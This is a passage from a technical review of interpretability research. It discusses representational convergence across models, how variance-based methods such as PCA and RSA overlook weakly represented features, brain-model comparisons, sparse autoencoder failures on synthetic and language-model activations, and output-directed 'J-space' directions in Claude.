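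The two readings overlap, since a learning process that favours easy features is itself a shared constraint, but they have different implications for hard features. If the similarity comes only from easy features, two networks could be very similar overall while representing the hard ones differently, whereas constraints that apply generally should make the hard features converge too.

Recent work disagrees about how much convergence there is, and we need to know that before asking which reading is right. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) re-examined the evidence by comparing similarity scores with the scores expected by chance. The chance baseline matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the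 best match can improve with model size by chance alone.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this correction largely removed the trend towards greater similarity in larger models on global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of inputs. The trend remained on local measures, which check whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in two models. Larger models therefore matched more closely in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the global trend because of how it handles the best match over layers, so they consider global convergence an open question.

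The evidence about what the models have in common slightly favours the easy-feature reading. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that the similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the answer is determined. The similarity was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. This suggests that models can represent a problem in much the same way and then process it differently. But this is not quite a test of the two readings, because a hard problem isn't the same as a hard feature.

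The same study found that untrained models, with random weights, were *more* alike than trained ones. They scored 0.864 on centred kernel alignment, a global measure of similarity, compared with 0.612 after training. The paper attributes much of the convergence to shared architecture. Random layers also preserve much of their input, so two untrained models that receive the same text will look similar. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

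*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models. Concepts related by topic clustered together reliably in three of them, but true synonyms that looked different on the surface did so in only one. The paper describes this as more consistent with alignment based on which words appear together in the training text than with a deeper agreement about meaning, but leaves the question open. If word co-occurrence counts as an easy feature, which seems reasonable, this result gives some support to the pessimistic reading, although four models is a small sample.

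A more direct test would be to train separate networks on the same easy and hard features and measure their agreement on each feature. Hermann and Lampinen's comparisons of small networks come close to this. Agreement was lower on nonlinear features, which fits the easy-feature reading. But it was still positive, which it would not be if each network had an entirely private code.

Convergence is therefore fairly strong evidence against the idea that trained networks encrypt everything, but much weaker evidence about any particular feature. A similarity score mostly reflects the features with the most variance, so two networks could score highly even if each represents a low-variance feature in a form that neither the other network nor an analyst's decoder could read.

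## What the biases do to principal components, similarity analysis and brain comparisons

Principal component analysis (PCA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and regression all give more weight to activity that varies more, so a bias in how much variance each feature explains also biases their results. The bias therefore matters even though few researchers measure that variance itself. Some of the consequences are mathematically certain, and Lampinen and colleagues demonstrate those only for clarity. They had to find others, such as the effect on new classifiers, by experiment.

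### Principal components

In the two-unit network, unit 1 (±3) carries the easy feature and unit 2 (±1) carries the hard one. An analyst who keeps only the first principal component retains 90% of the variance, but this fixes unit 2 at its average of zero. The simplified network still gets the easy answer right every time, but it can only guess the hard answer.

Lampinen and colleagues tried this on one of their trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). When they kept only the top two principal components of its penultimate layer, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

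They also trained networks on one hard feature and between one and four easy ones, and plotted the first six components. With one easy feature, the hard feature formed visible clusters on the third component. Each further easy feature pushed it back by one, so that with four it appeared only on the sixth. (The single easy feature took up two components when one would have been enough, which they found somewhat surprising.)

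The plotting method t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together rather than show the directions of greatest variation, worked better. It showed the hard feature fairly clearly alongside one or two easy ones, but with four, the hard feature would have been difficult to spot without labels. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a realistic network, with perhaps hundreds of features, some complex but important ones would disappear from any typical plot. They are extrapolating from networks with at most five features, but the prediction is plausible because most plots show only two or three dimensions.

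Dropping the top components instead of keeping them had the opposite effect, with the network losing the easy feature before the hard one. This suggests an easy way to check any explanation based on PCA, by running the network on only the part that the analysis discarded. If the network can still do some of its task, the explanation is incomplete.

### Simplified models that fail on harder inputs

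A more common check is whether the simplified network behaves like the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but not on harder ones. Their results motivated the PCA test above.

They trained small two-layer transformers on the same kind of bracket strings as in the Dyck experiments, with nesting up to 10 levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and the second attention layer does this. In that layer, each position has a *query* and a *key*, both lists of 32 numbers, and draws mostly on the positions whose keys best match its query.

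Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries either by projecting them onto the directions that account for most of the variation, using a method closely related to PCA, or by replacing each one with the centre of its cluster. They computed the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings.

As few as four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Both did worse when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, but the original could handle depths of 11 and 12, where an eight-dimensional version did poorly. The simplified versions seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and to lose some of the detail that identifies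 the exact depth.

Friedman and colleagues tried another simplification, which made no use of the training data. They forced the second layer to read only from the single best-matching position. The simplified model behaved like the original on every test except deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Unlike the previous simplification, this one would have led an analyst to expect the original to generalise better than it did.

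They then trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though there was no clear drop on more deeply nested Java. The gap between Java and the other languages was especially large when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. One attention head seemed to do much of this copying, and simplifying it reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

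There are at least two possible explanations. The directions came from training data, so they may omit features that matter only for unfamiliar inputs. If so, fitting them to more varied data would help. Or the features may be present in the training data but too weakly represented to survive the simplification. Friedman and colleagues consider both plausible and cite the 2024 experiments in support of the second, but they did not measure how much variance each feature explained. They also used small models and simplified only one component at a time.

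Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem. Early research on the retina used simple bars and grids. Later experiments with more natural scenes found neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. The simpler images could not have revealed these neurons.

### Representational similarity analysis

In the two-unit network, a difference in the easy feature adds 6² = 36 to the squared distance between two inputs, and a difference in the hard feature adds 2² = 4. Suppose we compare this network with one that has only unit 1 and another that has only unit 2. The correlations between their tables of distances are:

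| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Both features, and easy only | 0.998 |
| Both features, and hard only | −0.44 |
| Easy only, and hard only | −0.50 |

The bottom row gives the score for two networks with no feature in common. It is negative because there are only four inputs, so any two different inputs that agree on one feature must differ on the other. The network with both features therefore scores hardly better against the hard-only network than a network that doesn't compute the hard feature does. If both units had taken the values +1 and −1, the score against each single-feature network would have been 0.5.

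Hermann and Lampinen found this effect in trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues review it in the 2026 journal version of their paper for neuroscientists, and report that the hard-only networks didn't look particularly similar even to one another, although they had all learned the same task.

Stranger still, networks trained on several hard tasks were less similar to other networks trained on the same tasks than to networks trained on easy tasks that used the same input bits. Each combination of tasks had only five networks, but the 2024 paper reports the same pattern for other pairs of features.

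A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the distance table of each hard-task network is the sum of a part S that all the networks share, perhaps because it reflects the input bits, and a private part that is unrelated to anything in the others. S accounts for a fraction f of the variation in each of these tables, and the easy-task network's table consists of S alone. Then

$$\text{corr}(\text{hard}_1, \text{hard}_2) = f \qquad\qquad \text{corr}(\text{hard}_1, \text{easy}) = \sqrt{f}$$

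For any f between 0 and 1, √f is larger than f, so the two hard-task networks correlate more with the easy-task network than with each other. If f is 0.36, for example, they correlate at 0.6 with the easy-task network and at 0.36 with each other. The unshared parts of the two hard-task networks could still be different ways of computing the same function, like the two ways of building XOR.

The similarity that RSA measures between a network with both features and an easy-only network is real. As Lampinen and colleagues say, the two look alike because they share some of their computations. But it would be a mistake to conclude that they compute the same things overall, or that two networks with a low score must be doing different things.

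### Classifiers built on the representations

Lampinen and colleagues trained new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the MLPs' representations. When both features were reliable, classifiers of either kind leaned towards the easy one.

The two-unit network illustrates a possible reason. Suppose both features always match the label, so that the activity is (+3, +1) for yes and (−3, −1) for no. Of the many linear readouts that output +1 for yes and −1 for no, the one with the smallest weights puts 0.3 on unit 1 and 0.1 on unit 2. The easy feature contributes 0.9 to the answer and the hard feature 0.1, the same as their shares of the variance, so if the features later disagree, the classifier follows the easy one.

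This may also explain why the classifiers relied on both features equally when both were poor predictors. If each feature independently matches the label 70% of the time, the two disagree in 42% of the training examples, which gives a classifier plenty of evidence that they are equally reliable. If each matches 99% of the time, they disagree in only about 2%, so the relative size of the two signals has more influence.

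The neuroscientist Bakhtiari (2024) connects the classifier result with human vision. He and his colleagues showed people noisy versions of expanding motion, the pattern we see when we move forward, and of contracting motion. People tended to report contraction, even though a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain called MST has more neurons that prefer expansion, which might lead one to expect the opposite bias.

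His explanation is that people decide mainly by checking for expansion, which works well in everyday conditions. When noise weakens the signal, they conclude that expansion is absent and so report contraction. He then trained a classifier on a version of Lampinen's task in which both features were reliable, and tested it on data in which neither was reliable. As he had expected, the classifier's answers shifted towards reporting that the over-represented feature was absent.

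This evidence comes from one perceptual bias and a simplified simulation. The imbalance in MST is also between two kinds of motion rather than between easy and hard computations. Still, it is some evidence that uneven representation affects what brains do, as well as what researchers find in them.

### Conjectures about brains

Lampinen and colleagues did not analyse brain recordings, so their suggestions about neuroscience are conjectures. The most important concerns the practice of rating models by how well their activity predicts a brain's. If the two-unit network were the brain, a model that computed only the easy feature would explain 90% of the variance in the brain's activity. Adding the hard feature would double the number of features the model computes but raise its score by only 10 percentage points.

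A 2023 study by Conwell and colleagues found surprisingly little difference in how well various vision models match the brain. Lampinen and colleagues, who cite the study in their 2025 paper, suggest that the simplest or most common features, which almost any training would produce, may dominate the representations of all these models. Models that compute quite different things could then match the brain about equally well.

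The 2024 paper starts from another finding of the same study, that models which predict the brain equally well can still look different under RSA. It suggests that the models may compute the same functions but differ in which features they represent most strongly. The biases could therefore make different models look alike or similar models look different. Both could well happen, but an explanation that fits either result is hard to test with similarity scores alone.

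Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide more direct evidence about what the scores measure. They compared many vision networks with one another and with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of human brains. The dimensions that best matched the brain were the ones shared by networks with different designs, tasks and training data. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

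A model's similarity score therefore depends almost entirely on those few dimensions. This fits the conjecture, but a dimension can be universal without being simple, and the shared dimensions may be very important for vision. Chen and Bonner see them as a core set of representations that very different networks learn from natural images.

Lampinen and colleagues speculate that if brains also represent simple features more strongly, explaining most of the variance in brain activity might not be much of an achievement, because the most interesting signals could be in the remaining variance. They add that brains probably learn by different rules from artificial networks and have to save energy, which could change the biases.

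Another conjecture is about the *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best score any model could achieve given how noisy the data are. Researchers often calculate it from how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, which treats everything that differs between people as noise. But two people's brains could compute the same feature in incompatible ways, as hard-task networks seem to do, and then the ceiling would leave out something that both brains use.

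In the calculation above, comparing two hard-task networks would give a ceiling of 0.36. A model with only the shared part would score 0.6, well above this supposed maximum, even though it could do none of the hard tasks. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on several easy tasks matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched one another.

Some evidence suggests that this matters for real data. Lampinen and colleagues cite research on language comprehension by Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in which people shared a few important dimensions of brain activity, but those dimensions did not capture most of the explainable variance within each person. It is unclear how much of the rest contributes to understanding language, and some could be reliable but irrelevant activity. Measuring how well a person's responses predict their own responses to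 the same material on another occasion would at least separate individual differences from measurement noise.

If these conjectures are right, the errors could accumulate across a field. Lampinen and colleagues worry that researchers would keep studying the features that produce strong, reliable signals and neglect others that matter just as much. They call this a "streetlight effect", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. The problem would be worse if the strongest signals were also the easiest to interpret, because explanations based on them would seem especially convincing.

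### Would a different similarity measure help?

Lampinen and colleagues think it is good practice to compare systems with several measures, including ones that depend less on variance, but they doubt that this will solve the problem. Their RSA results were similar when they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activity patterns and ignores their lengths. The overall pattern also stayed the same when they compared the rankings of the distances instead of their exact values.

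In the two-unit network, using cosine distance doesn't change the balance between the features. Cosine distance ignores the overall length of each pattern, which leaves the relative sizes of the features within it unchanged. All four activity patterns have the same length, so the cosine distance between any two is the squared distance divided by 20. The squared distances of 36 and 4 become 1.8 and 0.2, which are in the same ratio.

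Some stricter measures match individual units between two systems. Lampinen and colleagues argue that these have a similar weakness, because they still rely on quantities such as the correlation between two units' activity. Most units in the networks they studied varied more with the easy feature, so two units could match well because of that feature alone.

Bakhtiari would rather measure the biases than remove them. He proposes that a good brain model should over-represent the same features as the brain, since these imbalances affect behaviour. In a simple simulation, he gave 70% of a population of neurons a preference for lines at 45 degrees, and its table of distances differed markedly from that of an evenly tuned population. RSA is therefore sensitive to such imbalances, though he says it isn't clear how they affect comparisons between networks. His proposal seems sensible as an additional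 test, but a model could match the brain's biases and still lack the features that the brain represents weakly.

A more drastic option is to rescale the activity so that every direction has the same variance. This works perfectly in the two-unit network, because both units matter equally and there are no other directions to amplify. In Lampinen's MLPs, at most two of the penultimate layer's 64 directions affect the answers, so after rescaling, those two would account for only about 3% of the total variance. Lampinen and colleagues still think modified measures are worth exploring.

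A better measure would weight each direction by how much it affects what the system does. For the last layer of an artificial network, the readout weights provide most of that information. For a brain or the earlier layers of a large model, researchers would have to determine it experimentally.

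## What sparse autoencoders recover and miss

Principal component analysis keeps only a few directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of thousands, so even a weakly represented feature could in principle have its own direction. But SAE training still mainly minimises squared error, and in recent experiments some dictionaries achieved low error while missing most of the features.

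### What the training objective rewards

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activity pattern x into a long list of numbers z that are nearly all zero, and a decoder, which multiplies each number by a dictionary direction d and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here x̂ is the rebuilt pattern and b is a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as

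$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many entries at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Neither term includes the network's output, so using an entry lowers the loss only if it helps reconstruct the activity.

To see which features this favours, suppose that a feature is on in a fraction p of the inputs and adds a pattern of size a whenever it is on, in a direction at right angles to all the others. Without an entry for this feature, the SAE makes an error of a² each time. With one, the best value for z is a − λ/2, and the entry reduces the average loss by

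$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as a is greater than λ/2. If a is smaller than that, the SAE does best by never using the entry.

The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to how often the feature is on, and it grows faster than the square of the feature's size. In the two-unit network, the easy signal has size 3 and the hard signal has size 1. If λ is 1, representing the easy signal gives 25 times as much benefit as representing the hard one. If λ is 2, representing the hard signal gives no benefit, even though it determines one of the network's two answers.

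Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active entries. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest activations for each input. This removes the fixed cut-off at λ/2, but large features can still displace small ones from the k places, and common features can displace rare ones from the dictionary. Lampinen and colleagues had this kind of bias in mind when they suggested that SAEs might neglect weakly represented features.

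Some researchers also judge an entry's importance by the size of its activations. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many features a network packs into its units by calculating each SAE feature's share of the total activation and treating that share as reflecting the feature's computational importance. In toy models, the estimate has a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. But inferring importance from activation relies on the same linking assumption, with magnitude in place of variance.

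### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each feature was a random direction, about 20 were on at a time, and all had similar sizes when on. The researchers gave each SAE 3,200 entries and set it to use about 20 at once, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.8).

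In one version, every feature was active equally often. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred, imitating the many rare features that SAEs find in real models.

| SAE type | Distinctive design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the largest activations for each input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs | 3 features out of 3,200 | 7–9% |
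| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each entry | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features had unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, so no one could have told from this score that the three weaker ones had missed more than 90% of the features. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

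A dictionary can miss so many features and still score well because some features occur much more often than others. The range of frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most frequent 8% of features account for a little over half of the total variance, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore lose 1,600 rare features with almost no effect on its score.

However, a preference for frequent features can't explain the results of the version in which all features were equally frequent. There, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered almost none of the features while explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on active features leaves fewer alternative ways to rebuild the activity. If many dictionaries rebuild the same activity about equally well, reconstruction error can't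 single out the true one, which is a problem of identifiability.

The experiment supports the prediction about rare features fairly well, but it doesn't test the prediction about weak ones, because all the features had similar sizes when active. The features were also independent, unlike those in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues tested the same four types of sparse autoencoder on a separate benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again matched the true features best.

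SAEs did even worse in a stricter test. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs with the standard penalty on artificial activity made from 256 features in 64 dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed the activity almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features, and on average each recovered only about 0.4% of them. The SAEs used about 12 to 28 times as many entries at once as there were active features.

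Plascencia required a cosine similarity of 0.95, a demanding criterion, but a looser one wouldn't have helped much because the best match for a typical feature was between 0.47 and 0.73 in most settings. Training for twice as long in the most promising setting made almost no difference, and a more common training procedure reached the same result faster.

In some of these tests, one feature was on only when another was also on. In the simplest such case, with two features, merging them into one entry should in theory minimise the objective. Plascencia's SAEs neither merged the features nor separated them properly. Calculating which solution minimises an objective, as above, therefore gives only a rough idea of what training will produce.

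### Random dictionaries on language models

With real models, researchers have to rely on indirect signs that an SAE has found meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues tested these signs by comparing ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. They trained each SAE on activity from Google's Gemma-2-2B or Meta's Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens.

The frozen-decoder baseline fixes the dictionary directions at random values and trains only the encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline fixes the encoder's weights at random values and trains only the thresholds and the dictionary. The "soft-frozen" baseline lets each dictionary direction change, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

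The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs in one middle layer of each model, with the Gemma score first and the Llama score second.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.49 |

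Probing measures how accurately a single entry can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the entries can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe what activates an entry and another use the description to predict when the entry would be active. On Gemma, the predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its entries scoring above 70%.

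An SAE can evidently do well on these tests even if its dictionary has moved little from a random start. For probing, Korznikov and colleagues suggest this happens because a few of the dictionary's tens of thousands of entries will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Researchers therefore need a comparison of this kind if they cite such scores as evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

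But across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with three training runs for each. The paper's headline figures use the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing, and no single baseline does that well on every test.

The soft-frozen baseline constrains its entries less than its name suggests. Each entry must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, but it can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a random one, so an entry could turn a long way towards a real feature. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces the reachable similarity to about 0.31. When Korznikov and colleagues made this change, the editing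 score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so this freedom is probably not the main reason for the high scores.

The editing scores on Llama are also hard to interpret. They average how often an edit changes the right fact and how often it leaves the others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. All four SAEs scored between 0.49 and 0.53, which may mean none edited the model well.

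Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticise how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They propose that anyone introducing a new type of SAE should train the three baselines alongside it. TopK SAEs showed the same pattern on Gemma as the other types, so the success of TopK SAEs with artificial features may not carry over to real models.

### What the reconstruction error contains

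*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that features that don't fit in an SAE's dictionary probably account for only part of the activity it fails to rebuild. If they accounted for all of it, larger dictionaries should eventually eliminate the error.

They studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each SAE, they looked for a matrix B that would best predict the error from the original activity, and divided the error into two parts:

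$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + \text{nonlinear error}$$

If the dictionary has no entry for a feature that the network represents as a direction, the error contains that feature's contribution. A linear map can at least partly recover that contribution from x, so missing features should mostly appear in the linear part, Bx.

The linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. As dictionaries grew, the total error shrank and the linear part accounted for less of it. But in the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as the SAEs used about the same number of entries at once. If this trend continues, making SAEs larger will never remove the nonlinear error.

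Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately, the nonlinear part was harder to reconstruct and its features were harder to interpret. They conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn.

Replacing a model's original activity with an SAE's reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse, and each part of the error, including the nonlinear part, contributed to this roughly in proportion to its size. This is one of the few results that partly support using size as a guide to importance, at least for errors as a whole. It doesn't show the same for individual features.

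The lower limit on the error is an extrapolation and may depend on the method. Choosing the active entries more carefully for each input reduced the nonlinear error very slightly, while using information from SAEs on earlier layers reduced it more. Splitting the error also doesn't show what the nonlinear part consists of. It could include features in a nonlinear form, activity that isn't sparse, or encoder mistakes.

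### When one direction has nearly all the variance

More recent work found that the score can hide most of the error. Many language models produce *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. These values can be nearly the same across texts, and the model uses them to control where its attention goes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that massive activations can concentrate up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer on the first principal component.

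Let w₁ be this component's share of the variance. An SAE rebuilds such a strong signal almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error lies elsewhere, and

$$\text{total share unexplained} \approx (1-w_1)\times\text{share unexplained outside the first component}$$

Delisle and Tan trained TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ten language models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The total-variance score therefore understated the error outside that component by a factor of about 890.

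The same component also distorted the search for important features. Delisle and Tan measured a dictionary entry's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set that entry to zero. They also checked whether SAEs trained from different random starts had a matching entry, meaning one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In five of the models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important entries had a match in another run, compared with 47–63% of all entries.

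The entries that matter most are harder to find again in another run because an SAE can rebuild one strong direction in many ways. To produce the pattern (10, 0), for example, one run might add (5, 3) and (5, −3), and another might add (5, 4) and (5, −4). The second numbers cancel in each case. If a researcher removes the entry that contributes (5, −3), the other entry's 3 no longer cancels, and the model receives a signal that was never in its activity.

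In four models where Delisle and Tan separated the two effects, the loss of this cancellation reproduced 88–100% of the damage. Those entries seemed important largely because of how the SAE had divided the signal, so even an intervention can give a misleading ranking when the parts it removes come from the SAE's dictionary.

To fix this, they remove the first component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This raised the share of matched entries among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. It also reduced the remaining reconstruction error by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. For an existing SAE, leaving out the entries that partly align with the component gave similar agreement without retraining.

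This repair is useful but partial. Between a third and just over half of the entries in the full dictionary still had no match in another run. In Qwen, the improved SAE still left about 22% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Delisle and Tan also used the corrected rankings to choose entries for switching a model's verbs between singular and plural. With an existing SAE, this raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in one model, but to less than 10% in two others.

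Another option is to rescale the activity before training so that all directions have nearly equal variance. In Qwen, this lowered the error outside the first component by 39%, while removing that component lowered it by 38% under the same limit on active entries. However, rescaling increased the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE.

The problem also varies between published SAEs. Delisle and Tan found that it barely affected the score for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the first component was typically about twice the reported error. For Qwen Scope, it was almost 100 times the reported error, but the two were about equal when they left out tokens with extreme activity, as its developers had done in training.

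### Do separate runs find the same features?

In a 2025 study that Delisle and Tan cite, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama-3-8B and found that only about 30% of the features recurred across random initializations. This makes it hard to treat an SAE's dictionary as a list of the model's features, because at least some of the entries must depend on the training run.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) examined how the amount of training data affects what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four types of SAE on activations from three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. They compared the smaller runs with the 500-million-token run by matching features one to one, using the encoder and the decoder.

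At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already fairly close to the full-data result. Agreement on features required much more data. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features had a strict match at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary's features have stabilised.

The increase is encouraging but a little hard to interpret, because a run that keeps more of the activity probably also shares more of its training data with the full run. That overlap could make the two more alike even if neither has found the true features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that smaller and larger samples should eventually give the same features, but only if the best dictionary is essentially unique and training finds it. Neither condition is certain in practice, and Plascencia's results suggest that training can fail to find the best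 dictionary.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting patterns that were far apart instead of choosing them at random, which gives common patterns less weight. The resulting features were easier for a language model to describe in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. The bias toward frequent features therefore depends partly on how researchers sample the activity, which they can adjust.

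The measures of agreement are not directly comparable. Delisle and Tan matched entries by their dictionary directions alone and let several entries share one match, while Ghosh and colleagues required a separate match for each. Delisle and Tan also used only five million tokens, which may have lowered the agreement they found.

Reproducibility also depends on the training objective. Delisle and Tan found that with the older penalty on the size of activations, 95–100% of the 50 most important entries recurred in every model. The penalty discourages cancelling pairs. In the example above, a single entry for (10, 0) takes 10 units of activation, while (5, 3) and (5, −3) together take about 11.7. Adding this penalty to TopK raised agreement on the top 50 from 6% to 95% in GPT-2, with almost no change in reconstruction.

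Yet TopK without the penalty recovered the most features in Korznikov's artificial data, while Plascencia's SAEs, which had the penalty, recovered almost none. A dictionary can therefore be reproducible but wrong, since two runs may agree only because they share a bias.

### The case for SAEs

The failures reported here are mostly failures to find *all* the features, or to know whether one has. The features that SAEs do recover can still be useful. They can include features nobody thought to look for, and Bereska and colleagues point to earlier work in which changing SAE features had predictable effects on behaviour. A dictionary that misses most of the rare features may still be a good place to start for a researcher who wants some real features to investigate.

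Instability may also matter less than the raw percentages suggest. A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the features that vary between runs carry little of the signal needed for reconstruction or prediction. These features also tend to fall within the same low-dimensional regions of activity each time, so two runs may capture the same information but divide it up differently. This is reassuring for many uses, but less so for reading each feature as a separate concept.

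The experiments also leave open the possibility that the true features can be recovered. TopK found almost all of them when they were equally common, and Plascencia cites theoretical arguments that sparse coding can, in principle, recover overlapping features. Larger dictionaries should recover more of the rare features, because SAEs learn groups such as cities and chemical elements in an order that depends on how often they occur, according to earlier research cited by Engels and colleagues. Better sampling, normalisation and separate treatment of massive activations can also help.

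These improvements would make a dictionary more complete, but they would not show that nothing is missing. In the artificial tests, researchers could count the missing features because they had planted the features themselves. In a language model, the usual scores barely change when the dictionary lacks an entry for a rare feature that adds almost nothing to the error. Some researchers now prefer to decompose a network's weights instead of its activity, partly for reasons like this.

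### A small part of the activity with a large effect

Another approach is to choose directions by their effect on the output from the start. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with several versions of the company's model Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated the average effect of a small change in activity on the final layer, at the same token position and later ones:

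$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_{\text{layer}}}\right]$$

Here h is the model's activity at a given layer, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Combining J with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Moving the activity in a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the patterns that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

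The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activity beyond what the same number of random directions explained. To test its role, the researchers split the model's representations of particular concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance.

They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and tried to replace it with another before the model named it. Swaps using the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps using the remainders. They had scaled both changes to the same size, so the difference came from their direction rather than their strength.

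Another experiment removed the strongest J-space directions while the model was running. Heavy removal reduced accuracy to near zero on two-step reasoning questions but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. The model still wrote fluently, so the other 90% or more of the variance clearly contributed to its output too.

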